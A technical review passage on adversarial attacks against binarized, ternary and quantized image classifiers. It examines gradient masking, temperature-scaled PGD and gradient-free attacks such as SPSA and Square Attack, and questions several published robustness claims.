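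A fair white-box test would use Expectation over Transformation, averaging straight-through gradients over many random draws of the weights at each step. The evaluator would increase the number of draws until accuracy stopped falling, then test each finished image on many new draws, because a single misclassification could be due to chance.

No one appears to have run this test on Galloway's network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *ARBiBench* that the random approach has been shown to give fake robustness, and cite Athalye and colleagues. But the nine defenses in Athalye and colleagues' study don't include Galloway's. The networks that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked had no randomness.

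The closest experiment is in Tan, Elovici and Binder's *Exploring the Back Alleys* (2019). They randomly binarized a ResNet-18, a larger network than Galloway's, and averaged its output over 10 draws, so the attack used this average. With a budget of 32/255, BIM succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 59% of MNIST images. It succeeded on every image in both datasets against the same design without randomness.

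Tan and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack did much worse than BIM against the random network, succeeding on 66% of CIFAR-10 images and 30% of MNIST images. They explain that the attack is designed to find the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the decision boundary, which shifts with every draw. Galloway and colleagues' figures of 71% and 38% come from the same attack, which may have favored their random network.

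Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, show how much measured robustness can depend on the number of random draws the attacker uses. Their network randomly rounds its inputs and features, but not its weights. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, its accuracy under PGD was 70.1% when the attacker used one draw and 53.1% with 16. With a budget of 0.1, it fell from 54.1% to 24.8%. The effect of the attacker's extra draws may be larger than these drops, because clean accuracy rose from 78.8% with one draw to 85.9% with 16, which suggests that the classifier was also averaging over more draws.

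Neither experiment can replace a test of Galloway's network, which randomizes only one layer's weights. How robust it is on MNIST remains unknown.

### Later comparisons with full precision

Later studies of networks with fixed binary weights reached conflicting conclusions. Panda and colleagues report that binarized networks resist FGSM better than full-precision ones. With 2-bit images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, their binarized CIFAR-100 network lost 1.6 points of accuracy, while the full-precision network lost 2.4. The difference is small and the attack is weak, and rounding the images probably accounts for most of the resistance in both networks. Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) compared binarized networks with pruned and distilled ones, and Zhao and colleagues cite their study as evidence that binarized networks are resilient. But *Defensive Tensorization* (2021)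 reports that binary networks were easier to fool on CIFAR-10.

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with seven binarization methods and ten attacks. The table gives some of their results as a share of each network's clean accuracy. The budget is 0.003 for FGSM and PGD on ImageNet and 0.03 for everything else.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binary | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binary |
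|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.7% | 14.5–43.6% | 14.0% | 22.0–47.7% |
| PGD | 7.9% | 0–4.6% | 2.5% | 5.7–26.3% |
| Square Attack | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% | 0.1% | 1.5–10.4% |
| Evolutionary (sees only the winning label) | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% | 49.5% | 79.1–84.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that binarized networks are more robust to black-box attacks on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, the evolutionary attack left the binarized networks with about 80% of their accuracy, while PGD with the same budget left them with less than 5%. The black-box attack must have missed adversarial examples for most of the images the networks still classified correctly, so its result doesn't show that they are robust.

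The white-box results on ImageNet are harder to dismiss, but they apply only to a tiny budget. A change of 0.003 is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, and with a budget of 0.03, white-box attacks reduced the binarized networks' accuracy to zero. The original binarization method, which has no scaling factor, had the best white-box results on ImageNet. Large class scores may have weakened FGSM and PGD against it, as Galloway and colleagues suspected of their plain network. But it also did best under DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both use the class scores rather than the probabilities, so saturated probabilities can't explain those results. The jumps in the activations could still have given both attacks misleading gradients.

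Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that binarization helps when a network has too little data or capacity. They trained binary and full-precision networks on ten ImageNet classes. The full-precision network was more robust under PGD when trained on 6,000 images per class, but the binary network was more robust with 1,200. The binary network also did better when they made both networks much narrower. These results fit the regularization argument, but the experiments used only PGD, so gradient masking could also have affected them.

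### How ternary weights work

A ternary network also allows weights of zero. Li, Zhang and Liu (2016), in *Ternary weight networks*, replace a layer's weights w with αT, where α is a scaling factor and

Tᵢ = +1 if wᵢ > t, −1 if wᵢ < −t, and 0 otherwise

The scale α and the threshold t are chosen to minimize the Euclidean distance between αT and the original weights. For a given t, the best α is the average absolute value of the weights that don't become zero. Take the weights 0.9, -0.7, 0.1 and -0.05, with t = 0.3. The last two become zero and α is 0.8, which gives 0.8, -0.8, 0 and 0, with a squared error of 0.03. Binary weights with the best single scale, 0.4375, have a squared error of 0.55.

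Bernhard and colleagues describe a variant that learns separate scales for positive and negative weights. According to *Trained Ternary Quantization* (2016), ternary weights need a sixteenth of the storage of full-precision ones, and error is lowest when 30% to 50% of the ternary weights are zero. In *Ternary Neural Networks for Resource-Efficient AI Applications* (2016), Alemdar, Leroy and colleagues make the activations ternary too and train the network to imitate a teacher network.

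Ternary weights now reduce accuracy only slightly. *FTerViT* (2026) reports 97.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a fully ternary vision transformer, compared with 97.52% at full precision. The ternary model takes up 1.53 megabytes, down from 22.9.

Changes to inputs with zero weights have no effect, but the scaling factor largely cancels this benefit. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the worst direction, a weighted sum moves by ε times the total size of the weights. In the example, this is 1.75ε at full precision, 1.6ε with ternary weights, and 1.75ε with scaled binary weights, which keep the same total because each of the four has the average size. Converting the weights therefore barely changes the attacker's power over a single weighted sum. A whole network could still differ, since training with coarse weights can lead it to learn different features.

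### Robustness claims for ternary networks

There is much less evidence for ternary networks than for binary ones. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes the most direct claim of robustness, for a network that combines stochastic ternary quantization with Jacobian regularization, a training penalty on large derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of spoken commands, the network did better on average than existing models for small devices under several white-box and black-box attacks.

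Comparing the network with other designs can't show what the ternary weights contribute, because the Jacobian penalty is also a defense. It directly limits how much a small change in the input can affect the output. If the weights are still random when the network is attacked, the white-box tests also need to average gradients over random draws of the weights, as with Galloway's network.

*An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Models with High Efficiency* (2020) combines ternary and 4-bit weights with adversarial training, which also makes full-precision networks more robust. It also reports that 50.71% of the convolutional weights in one ternary network were zero, but the zeros were so scattered that only 16 of 627 channels were entirely zero and could be removed. Adversarial training scattered the zeros more than ordinary training did.

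A direct test would be fairly easy, because PGD doesn't have to approximate the rounding if only the weights are ternary and they are fixed. An evaluator could train the same network once with full-precision weights and once with ternary weights, adding no other defense, then check that large class scores aren't masking the gradient and attack both versions with the same budget.

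## Vanishing gradients in binarized networks and the attack that restores them

Ordinary PGD often fails against binarized networks, which is one reason some researchers thought they were robust. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this failure to gradients that vanish before they reach the pixels, and show that multiplying a network's class scores by a single number usually repairs the attack.

The experiments compared full-precision networks, networks with binary weights, and fully binarized networks, whose activations are also binary. The binarized networks have binary weights in every layer, including the first and last. The main tests use CIFAR-10 and PGD with 20 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are standard image classifier designs. The last column of the table shows results for the repaired attack, which used a single random start.

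| Design | Version | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Repaired PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Fully binarized | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | Full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
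| VGG-16 | Fully binarized | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Gupta and Ajanthan first checked for the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Running PGD for longer didn't make the attack stronger, and adversarial examples crafted on the full-precision network fooled the binarized networks more often than white-box PGD did. Both results suggest masking. A third check didn't reveal it on ResNet-18, where accuracy fell normally as the perturbation budget grew. They attribute this to PGD's random start, which can move the image farther under a larger budget and may fool the network even when the gradient is useless.

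Gupta and Ajanthan then narrowed down the cause. The networks have no random parts, which rules out stochastic gradients. The networks also train successfully with gradients, which Gupta and Ajanthan take to rule out shattered ones. That second inference is sound for networks in which only the weights are binary, because their outputs have ordinary gradients with respect to the pixels. It is less convincing for fully binarized networks, because the straight-through estimator can be good enough for training and still mislead an attacker.

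### Two factors in the gradient

The gradient that PGD follows is a product of two factors:

∇ₓL = (p − y) · J

Here p lists the probabilities the network gives to each class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The error signal, p − y, is how fast the loss changes with each class score. J is the input-output Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score changes with each pixel value. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. If either factor is zero, the attacker gets no gradient.

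The probabilities come from the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the z values are the logits. Suppose three classes have logits of 240, 80 and 40, and the first is correct. The second class then has a probability of about e⁻¹⁶⁰, or 10⁻⁷⁰, and the third is even less likely. Both are too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0. The error signal is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient, whatever the Jacobian. Changing PGD's step size can't help, because PGD multiplies it by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero.

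With a smaller lead, such as 20, the gradient loses only the term that would lower the correct class's score, so it is incomplete but not zero.

Gupta and Ajanthan measured how many gradient entries were zero on 500 correctly classified images by taking the Euclidean length of the vector of gradient signs. This length is about 55.4 if none of the 3,072 entries is zero. The average for the ResNet-18 with binary weights was 43.9. If each image's gradient had either no zero entries or only zeros, about a fifth of the images had no gradient. PGD failed on 29% of the images this network classified correctly, so missing gradients could explain most of these failures.

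In the fully binarized ResNet-18, almost no gradient entries were zero, yet PGD failed on about a tenth of the correctly classified images. Incomplete gradients could explain this, or the gradients may have vanished only after the attack began.

### Temperature scaling

The repair is to multiply all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so every prediction stays the same, and an image that fools the scaled network also fools the original. The gradient becomes

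∇ₓL(β) = (p(β) − y) · βJ

With β = 0.01, the logits in the first example become 2.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and the probabilities become 0.748, 0.151 and 0.101. The error signal is now −0.252, 0.151 and 0.101, so PGD can lower the first score and raise the other two. The Jacobian is a hundred times smaller, but this doesn't weaken an attack with a per-pixel budget, which uses only the signs of the gradient.

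If β is too small, the attack fails for a different reason. As β approaches zero, the probabilities become equal and the error signal reaches its maximum, but βJ shrinks to zero, so the gradient vanishes. The gradient's direction also gets worse before it vanishes. With ten equal probabilities, the error signal is −0.9 for the correct class and +0.1 for each of the others. The attack then pushes up all nine wrong classes equally, although raising one of them above the correct class would be enough.

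This matters most for networks whose logits are already small. In a full-precision network with adversarial training, the average error signal was about 25 times larger than in an ordinary network. Setting β to 0.1 weakened PGD against the adversarially trained network, raising its accuracy under attack from 48.73% to 61.27%. A fixed β of 0.01 also raised the CLEVER score of the fully binarized ResNet-18 from 0.72 to 3.16. This score estimates robustness from gradients. Choosing β by either of the methods described below lowered it to about 0.3.

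An attack sometimes needs to make the logits larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a full-precision defense that weights training images by how close they are to a class boundary. The paper's attack multiplies the logits by 10 before running PGD.

### Two ways to choose the scale

Gupta and Ajanthan's first method, Network Jacobian Scaling, uses the singular values of the Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a signal in different directions. If they are all close to 1, the error signal reaches the pixels at about its original strength. The method therefore sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value, estimated from 100 test images. The average was 8.1 for the full-precision ResNet-18 and 35.3 for the version with binary weights, which gives the binary version a β of about 0.028.

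The softmax may still be saturated after this, so the method also requires the correct class's probability to stay at least ρ below 1. With d classes and a gap of γ between the highest and lowest logits, this is certain if

β < −ln( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ

Gupta and Ajanthan use ρ = 0.01. With ten classes, β must then be below about 6.8/γ, or 0.034 for a gap γ of 200. The choice of ρ hardly matters for ordinary binarized networks. With values of ρ from 0.00001 to 0.2, the attack left the fully binarized ResNet-18 with at most 0.15% accuracy.

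Their second method, Hessian Norm Scaling, chooses a separate β for each image and has no setting like ρ. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the pixels change. Its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm is zero when β is zero, and also when β is large enough to saturate the softmax, because the gradient is then zero and stays zero nearby. The method tries 100 values of β between these extremes and keeps the one with the largest norm for the rest of the attack.

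A two-class ReLU network illustrates which β this method tends to choose. Its Hessian norm is proportional to β²·p(1 − p), where p is the correct class's probability. The norm is largest when the correct class's logit leads by about 2.4 after scaling, where p is about 92%. For an original lead of 160, the best β is 2.4/160 = 0.015.

Both methods are cheap. FGSM took 0.015 seconds per image without scaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian method and 0.093 with the Hessian method.

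Gupta and Ajanthan explain the attack's success partly by improvements in the Jacobian's singular values, but their measurements support a larger error signal as the main cause. Multiplying the Jacobian by β changes all its singular values by the same factor, so it can't make them more equal. In the fully binarized ResNet-18, the average singular value was 1.11, already close to the ideal of 1. The Jacobian method moved it farther away, to 0.22, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. The average length of the error signal rose from 0.009 to 0.12.

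### How far accuracy fell

With either method, the attack reduced all five designs with binary weights to 0.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with between 9% and 47% under ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-100, Gupta and Ajanthan used 10 steps and a perturbation budget of 4, and no network with binary weights kept more than 2.73% accuracy. Scaling also strengthened FGSM, which reduced the VGG-16 with binary weights to about 4% accuracy, compared with 57.55% without scaling.

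Gradient masking varied widely between network designs. The fully binarized VGG-16 kept 78.01% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but fully binarized versions of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, two deeper designs, kept less than 1%. A robustness claim based on one design may therefore not hold for another, even with the same binarization method.

Other attacks can also get around a saturated softmax, including those that use Croce and Hein's DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. In the first example it is −(240 − 80)/(240 − 40) = −0.8, both before and after scaling. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD they developed for AutoAttack, starts with steps twice the size of the budget and halves them when progress stalls. Gupta and Ajanthan compared their attack with Auto-PGD using the DLR loss and with Square Attack:

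| Network | Ordinary PGD | Auto-PGD with DLR loss | Square Attack | Temperature-scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, fully binarized | 8.57% | 6.32% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 8.23% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, fully binarized | 78.01% | 0.38% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

The DLR loss alone exposes most of the false robustness, so the main finding doesn't depend on temperature scaling. The comparison may also be unfair to Auto-PGD, because Gupta and Ajanthan ran it for 20 steps, as in their other experiments, while AutoAttack uses 100.

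The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that already fools the network and moves it closer to the original. It reduced the accuracy of the fully binarized networks to 0.81% and 0.10%, but took hours. On a small MNIST network, temperature-scaled PGD changed more predictions at every budget than the integer-programming attack designed for binarized networks.

A modified DLR loss also restored the gradients of the saturated ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. The standard DLR loss needs at least three classes, and these networks had only two.

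*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives the scale from the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Its method recomputes the scale before every step, because the logits change as the attack alters the image. A scale that suits the clean image may be too small once the correct class's lead has shrunk.

### Binary weights after adversarial training

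An ordinary full-precision network has almost no robustness at a budget of 8, so finding that a binarized network has none doesn't show which kind is more robust. Adversarially trained networks allow a more useful comparison. Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet-18 on seven-step PGD examples with full-precision weights and with weights binarized by three methods. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its last column gives the lower result of the two scaling methods.

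| Weights | Ordinary PGD | Brendel and Bethge attack | Temperature-scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73% | 48.43% | 47.17% |
| Binary (BinaryConnect) | 41.29% | 40.14% | 39.34% |
| Binary (GD-tanh) | 42.77% | 42.94% | 42.14% |
| Binary (MD-tanh-S) | 41.34% | 40.69% | 40.67% |

Scaling lowered these figures by less than two points, and a different kind of attack gave similar results. Gradient masking therefore seems minor here, and binary weights made the network 5 to 8 points less robust. This is stronger evidence against the original robustness claim than the zeros in the earlier tables, though it covers only one design and no network with binary activations.

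Using temperature-scaled PGD during training brought no clear benefit. Gupta and Ajanthan explain that training starts from a random initialization designed to give good gradients, so the scaling does little to improve them.

### Networks that need no repair

On ImageNet, temperature scaling made no difference. Fully binary networks perform poorly there, so developers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to the other layers. Ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely against these networks. This agrees with the earlier MNIST results, where binarized networks with a learned scale showed no advantage under FGSM and no sign of masking under the transfer attack.

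Temperature scaling also can't help when the Jacobian itself is zero in some directions, since multiplying zero by β still gives zero. Gupta and Ajanthan didn't encounter this problem in their experiments. They expect the attack to work on networks with several bits per weight, but tested it only on binarized ones.

### What ARBiBench adds

Zhao and colleagues cite this study in ARBiBench, but none of their ten attacks uses temperature scaling or the DLR loss. On CIFAR-10, the omission probably makes little difference to their results for undefended networks, because ordinary PGD already reduced every binarized network to less than 5% of its clean accuracy.

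It could matter more on ImageNet, where large logits may have helped the binarized network without scaling factors. Under PGD, that network kept 26.3% of its clean accuracy, while those with various forms of scaling kept 5.7% to 13.1%. Large logits are less likely to explain why the scaled networks also did better than the full-precision one. Temperature-scaled PGD would be a quick test of this.

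ARBiBench's clearest sign of masking is in its tests of defenses on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues applied two forms of adversarial training, Mądry's and TRADES, to a full-precision network and to a binarized one without scaling factors. With a budget of 0.03, the networks kept these shares of their clean accuracy:

| Network | Training | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Mądry's | 52.8% | 55.3% |
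| Full precision | TRADES | 60.2% | 61.3% |
| Binarized | Mądry's | 68.0% | 22.2% |
| Binarized | TRADES | 65.4% | 46.8% |

The binarized network with Mądry's training had the highest accuracy of the four under PGD, but only about a third of that accuracy under Square Attack, which uses far less information. The black-box tests used only 500 images, but that can't explain a gap of 46 points. PGD must have missed adversarial examples for many of the test images, and probably did so during training too. The full-precision networks show no such gap, and neither does Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained network with binary weights, which kept 46.67% accuracy under Square Attack and 41.34% under PGD. The binary activations or the missing scaling factors may therefore be responsible.

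Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation for why undefended binarized networks resist many black-box attacks. Maps show that the image regions that most influence a prediction are smaller for binarized networks, so a search without gradients is less likely to hit the right pixels. If so, adversarial examples are harder to find but not necessarily rarer. Zhao and colleagues find the same contrast between small and large datasets in an extended version of the benchmark, which the University of Oulu's 6G Flagship research program listed in September 2025. They again link the contrast to data size and network capacity.

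### Newer claims and newer attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-bit Convolutional Neural Networks*, Frickenstein, Sampath and colleagues (2024) claim robustness for networks that approximate each set of full-precision weights as a sum of several binary sets, each with its own learned scale. They attacked ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD with a budget of 2. A network with three sets of binary weights and one of binary activations kept 14.3% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary 2-bit network and 1.0% for a full-precision one.

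They explain that the straight-through estimator creates a large mismatch between the real network and the gradients, so attackers need stronger gradient-based attacks. This describes gradient masking better than it describes robustness. They rule out masking because the estimator lets gradients pass through every rounding operation, but Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binarized VGG-16 was trained with the same estimator and still had 78% accuracy under PGD. The estimator keeps rounding from blocking the gradient, but a saturated softmax can still make it vanish.

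Frickenstein and colleagues tuned the attack's step size and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, but neither measure restores a vanished gradient. With adversarial training and a perturbation budget of 8, their best ResNet-56 kept 52.0% accuracy, compared with 38.5% for the full-precision version. This result contradicts Gupta and Ajanthan's comparison, but it comes from 20-step PGD alone, which looks unreliable for the binarized networks in ARBiBench.

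The other factor, the Jacobian, can also cause the gradient to vanish. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues study spiking networks, where attacks replace each neuron's derivative with that of a smooth curve. The curve's derivative is close to zero for inputs far from the neuron's threshold. Temperature scaling can't restore a signal lost inside the network, so Wang and colleagues adjust the curve's sharpness during the attack to suit the neurons' current inputs. Together with a new method for choosing step sizes, this substantially raised the attack's success rates, including against adversarially trained networks. They conclude that earlier tests had greatly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks.

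## Quantized activations and attacks that use no gradient

Many of the binarized networks in the last two sections quantize their activations as well as their weights. Rounding the weights changes the gradients an attacker measures, while rounding the activations turns the activation functions into step functions, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Slopes and steps

Suppose a neuron multiplies two pixel values by weights of 0.83 and −0.41 and adds the results. Rounding the weights to multiples of 0.5 gives 1 and −0.5. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 now raises the sum by 0.01 instead of 0.0083. Rounding has changed the slope, but backpropagation still computes it exactly, so FGSM and PGD work as they would on any network.

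Rounding the neuron's output instead makes it change in steps rather than smoothly. With the original weights and 2-bit outputs on a range from 0 to 1, a sum of 0.40 is rounded to 1/3. The output stays at 1/3 until the first pixel has risen by about 0.12, then jumps to 2/3.

If every path from the pixels to the class scores passes through a rounded layer, the scores also change in steps. But these steps can be very small, because a network has so many activations. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Bernhard and colleagues tested has 128 filters and produces over 100,000 activations per image, so a slight change to the whole image nearly always pushes some of them across a threshold. Over many steps, the scores approximate a slope, and an attack can succeed if it measures that slope over a suitable distance.

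### Tanh-based quantization

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples via Fixed and Dynamic Quantized Activation Functions*, proposed rounded activations as a defense. They start from Goodfellow's observation that many small changes add up in a weighted sum, and argue that rounding each neuron's output should stop the changes from growing. Their n-bit activation function has three steps:

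y = tanh(x)

y′ = y / (2 · max|y|) + ½

output = 2 · round( (2ⁿ − 1) · y′ ) / (2ⁿ − 1) − 1

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and max|y| is the largest absolute value of y in the layer. With 2 bits, the possible outputs are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. For an input of 0.5, y is 0.46. If max|y| is 1, y′ is 0.73, and 3 × 0.73 = 2.19 rounds to 2, so the output is 0.33.

A second version of the defense learns the thresholds during adversarial training. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the networks were trained with PGD, and the white-box attacks used a perturbation budget of 0.031.

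| Activations | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | Transfer from a VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.59% | 58.16% | 48.70% | – |
| 3 bits | 84.17% | 74.51% | 75.01% | 60.85% |
| 2 bits | 85.76% | 76.37% | 79.83% | 60.46% |
| 1 bit | 83.16% | 76.09% | 77.62% | 49.18% |

The quantized networks show two of the warning signs of gradient masking, so the gain of up to 31 points in the PGD column may overstate their robustness. FGSM succeeds more often than PGD at every precision, and a transfer attack from a separately trained network succeeds more often than either. If the transfer attack used the same budget as PGD, then PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 28% of the images when activations were 1-bit.

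Two other results also look more like failures of the attack than evidence of robustness. The Carlini-Wagner attack never succeeded against the adversarially trained networks, including the full-precision one, even though the attack has no limit on perturbation size. ZOO, a black-box attack based on it, fooled what appears to be the same full-precision network on 81.75% of images, but its success rate against the quantized networks was zero. Rakin and colleagues explain that ZOO can't approximate the gradient through the rounding, which describes gradient masking.

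### The re-test

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2-bit activations and PGD training. They also tested a network with the same precision but with ReLU6 instead of tanh. For the black-box attack, they crafted images on a separate VGG-16, which also had PGD training.

| ResNet-18 activations | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Black-box transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
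| 2 bits, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The white-box attack is 15 points stronger than the black-box attack on the full-precision network, as expected, but 9 points weaker on the tanh network. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 9% of the test images on the tanh network, so at least 9 points of that network's apparent 20-point advantage are false.

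The re-test doesn't show how much of the advantage is real. Lin and colleagues conclude that the tanh network is less robust than the full-precision one because it did worse under the transfer attack. But a transfer attack's success depends on how similar the two networks are, and 61.57% is only an upper bound on the tanh network's true robustness, which could be above the full-precision network's 50.51% or far below it. Settling this would take a stronger direct attack.

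The ReLU6 network shows no sign of gradient masking and no gain in robustness. Its accuracy under PGD is slightly lower than the full-precision network's, but both keep about the same share of their clean accuracy (62% and 61%). Its activations are as coarse as the tanh network's, so rounding alone can't explain the tanh result. Lin and colleagues attribute that result to the tanh function itself but don't explain how it masks the gradient.

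A likely explanation is that the straight-through estimator ignores the derivative of the rounding but not that of tanh. The derivative of tanh is 1 for an input of 0, about 0.07 for an input of 2 and 0.01 for an input of 3. Three neurons in a row with inputs of 3 therefore shrink the gradient to about a millionth of its size. Tanh shrinks the gradient far more along some paths than others, so the gradient's signs, which are all that PGD uses, mostly reflect the few neurons whose inputs are near zero. Shrinking the whole gradient equally would not change the signs. ReLU6 does not shrink the gradient for inputs between 0 and 6, where its derivative is exactly 1.

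### Three attacks without backpropagation

Attackers can avoid a misleading gradient by using only the network's outputs. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the slope for one pixel value at a time, using the two-query formula from the section on gradient masking with a probe size η of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A full gradient would take 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for a color image of 299 by 299 pixels. ZOO therefore picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes, updates those values and picks again. The updates use Adam, a standard optimization method that adjusts the step size for each value separately.

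The function whose slope ZOO estimates, f, combines the size of the perturbation with a loss, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. For an untargeted attack, the loss is

max( log p_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ log pᵢ, −κ )

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The logarithm matters because a confident network gives almost all the probability to one class, and the raw probabilities then hardly respond to a small change. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so the attacker can get this margin without seeing the logits. This fails if the softmax is so saturated that the computer stores a probability as zero.

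Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, change all the pixels at once. Their attack uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimization method from 1992. It draws a random list v with +1 or −1 for every pixel value and computes

g = v · ( f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ) / 2δ

Two queries give an estimate of the slope for every pixel value, but each estimate also contains the effects of all the other pixel values. SPSA averages over many random lists to reduce this noise. If all 3,072 slopes in a CIFAR-10 image are the same size, the noise in one estimate is about √3,071 ≈ 55 times as large as the slope. Averaging over 128 lists reduces this to 4.9 times, and the estimate would then have the right sign for about 58% of pixel values. With 8,192 lists, the noise falls to 0.6 times the slope, and the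 sign would be right for about 95%.

Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 lists per step, a probe size δ of 0.01 and up to 100 steps, for a total of up to 1.6 million queries per image. Their f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. With the same number of slope estimates per step, SPSA was much stronger than ZOO even on an undefended ImageNet network. With 256 estimates, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29% and ZOO to 72%, and with 8,192 they reduced it to 0% and 10%.

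SPSA also works against defenses that use rounding. It reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier protected by JPEG compression to 0% with a budget of 2. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where masking should be minor, it was slightly weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 51% compared with 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for another adversarially trained network, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

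The third attack doesn't estimate slopes at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe's color values up or down by the full budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each color channel, set the perturbation inside the square to plus or minus the full budget.
3. Keep the change if it lowers the correct class's lead. Otherwise, undo it.
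4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller over time.

With the usual settings and a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image shrink from 7 by 7 pixels to single pixels. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters also cover small squares. On an ImageNet network, the attack took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels in random directions.

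Each trial in Square Attack can change a pixel value by up to twice the budget, so it doesn't matter if the loss is flat over tiny distances. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on Mądry's MNIST network with a Euclidean budget rather than the per-pixel budget it was trained for, a setting where gradient masking is known to weaken PGD. With a budget of 2, PGD with 100 random starts left 59.8% accuracy, Bandits (another attack that estimates slopes from nearby queries) left 80.1%, and Square Attack left 16.7%.

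However, Square Attack can also stall when every change it tests leaves the loss the same or higher, because it keeps a change only if the loss falls. Against Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binarized networks, it was much weaker than temperature-scaled PGD.

### Direct attacks on quantized networks

Bernhard and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, rounding either the weights alone or both the weights and the activations to between 1 and 4 bits. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM and SPSA, using a perturbation limit of 0.03, and with the Carlini-Wagner attack and ZOO, using no limit.

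| Attack | Full precision | Weights only, 1–4 bits | Weights and activations, 1 bit | Weights and activations, 2–4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87–88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11–19% | 66% | 17–19% |
| BIM | 7% | 6–8% | 66% | 6–11% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 5–6% | 11% | 5–9% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 73–83% |

Networks with rounded weights, even 1-bit weights, behaved almost exactly like the full-precision network under every attack. Gupta and Ajanthan did find gradient masking in networks with binary weights, but they also binarized the last layer, which Bernhard and colleagues kept in full precision.

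Rounding the activations had an inconsistent effect. Against the fully binarized network, BIM's 100 small steps did no better than FGSM's single large one. SPSA did far better within the same perturbation budget, so at least half of the test images had adversarial examples that BIM missed.

Bernhard and colleagues attribute the masking to the rounded activations, and think the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded because it uses the straight-through estimator. But FGSM and BIM use the same estimator, so it can't explain why accuracy was 66% under BIM and 11% under Carlini-Wagner. The gap could instead come from the loss functions, since Carlini-Wagner's uses the logits, which a saturated softmax doesn't affect, while BIM uses cross-entropy. It could also come from the size of the changes. The largest pixel change in Carlini-Wagner's successful images averaged 0.08, while BIM's budget was 0.03.

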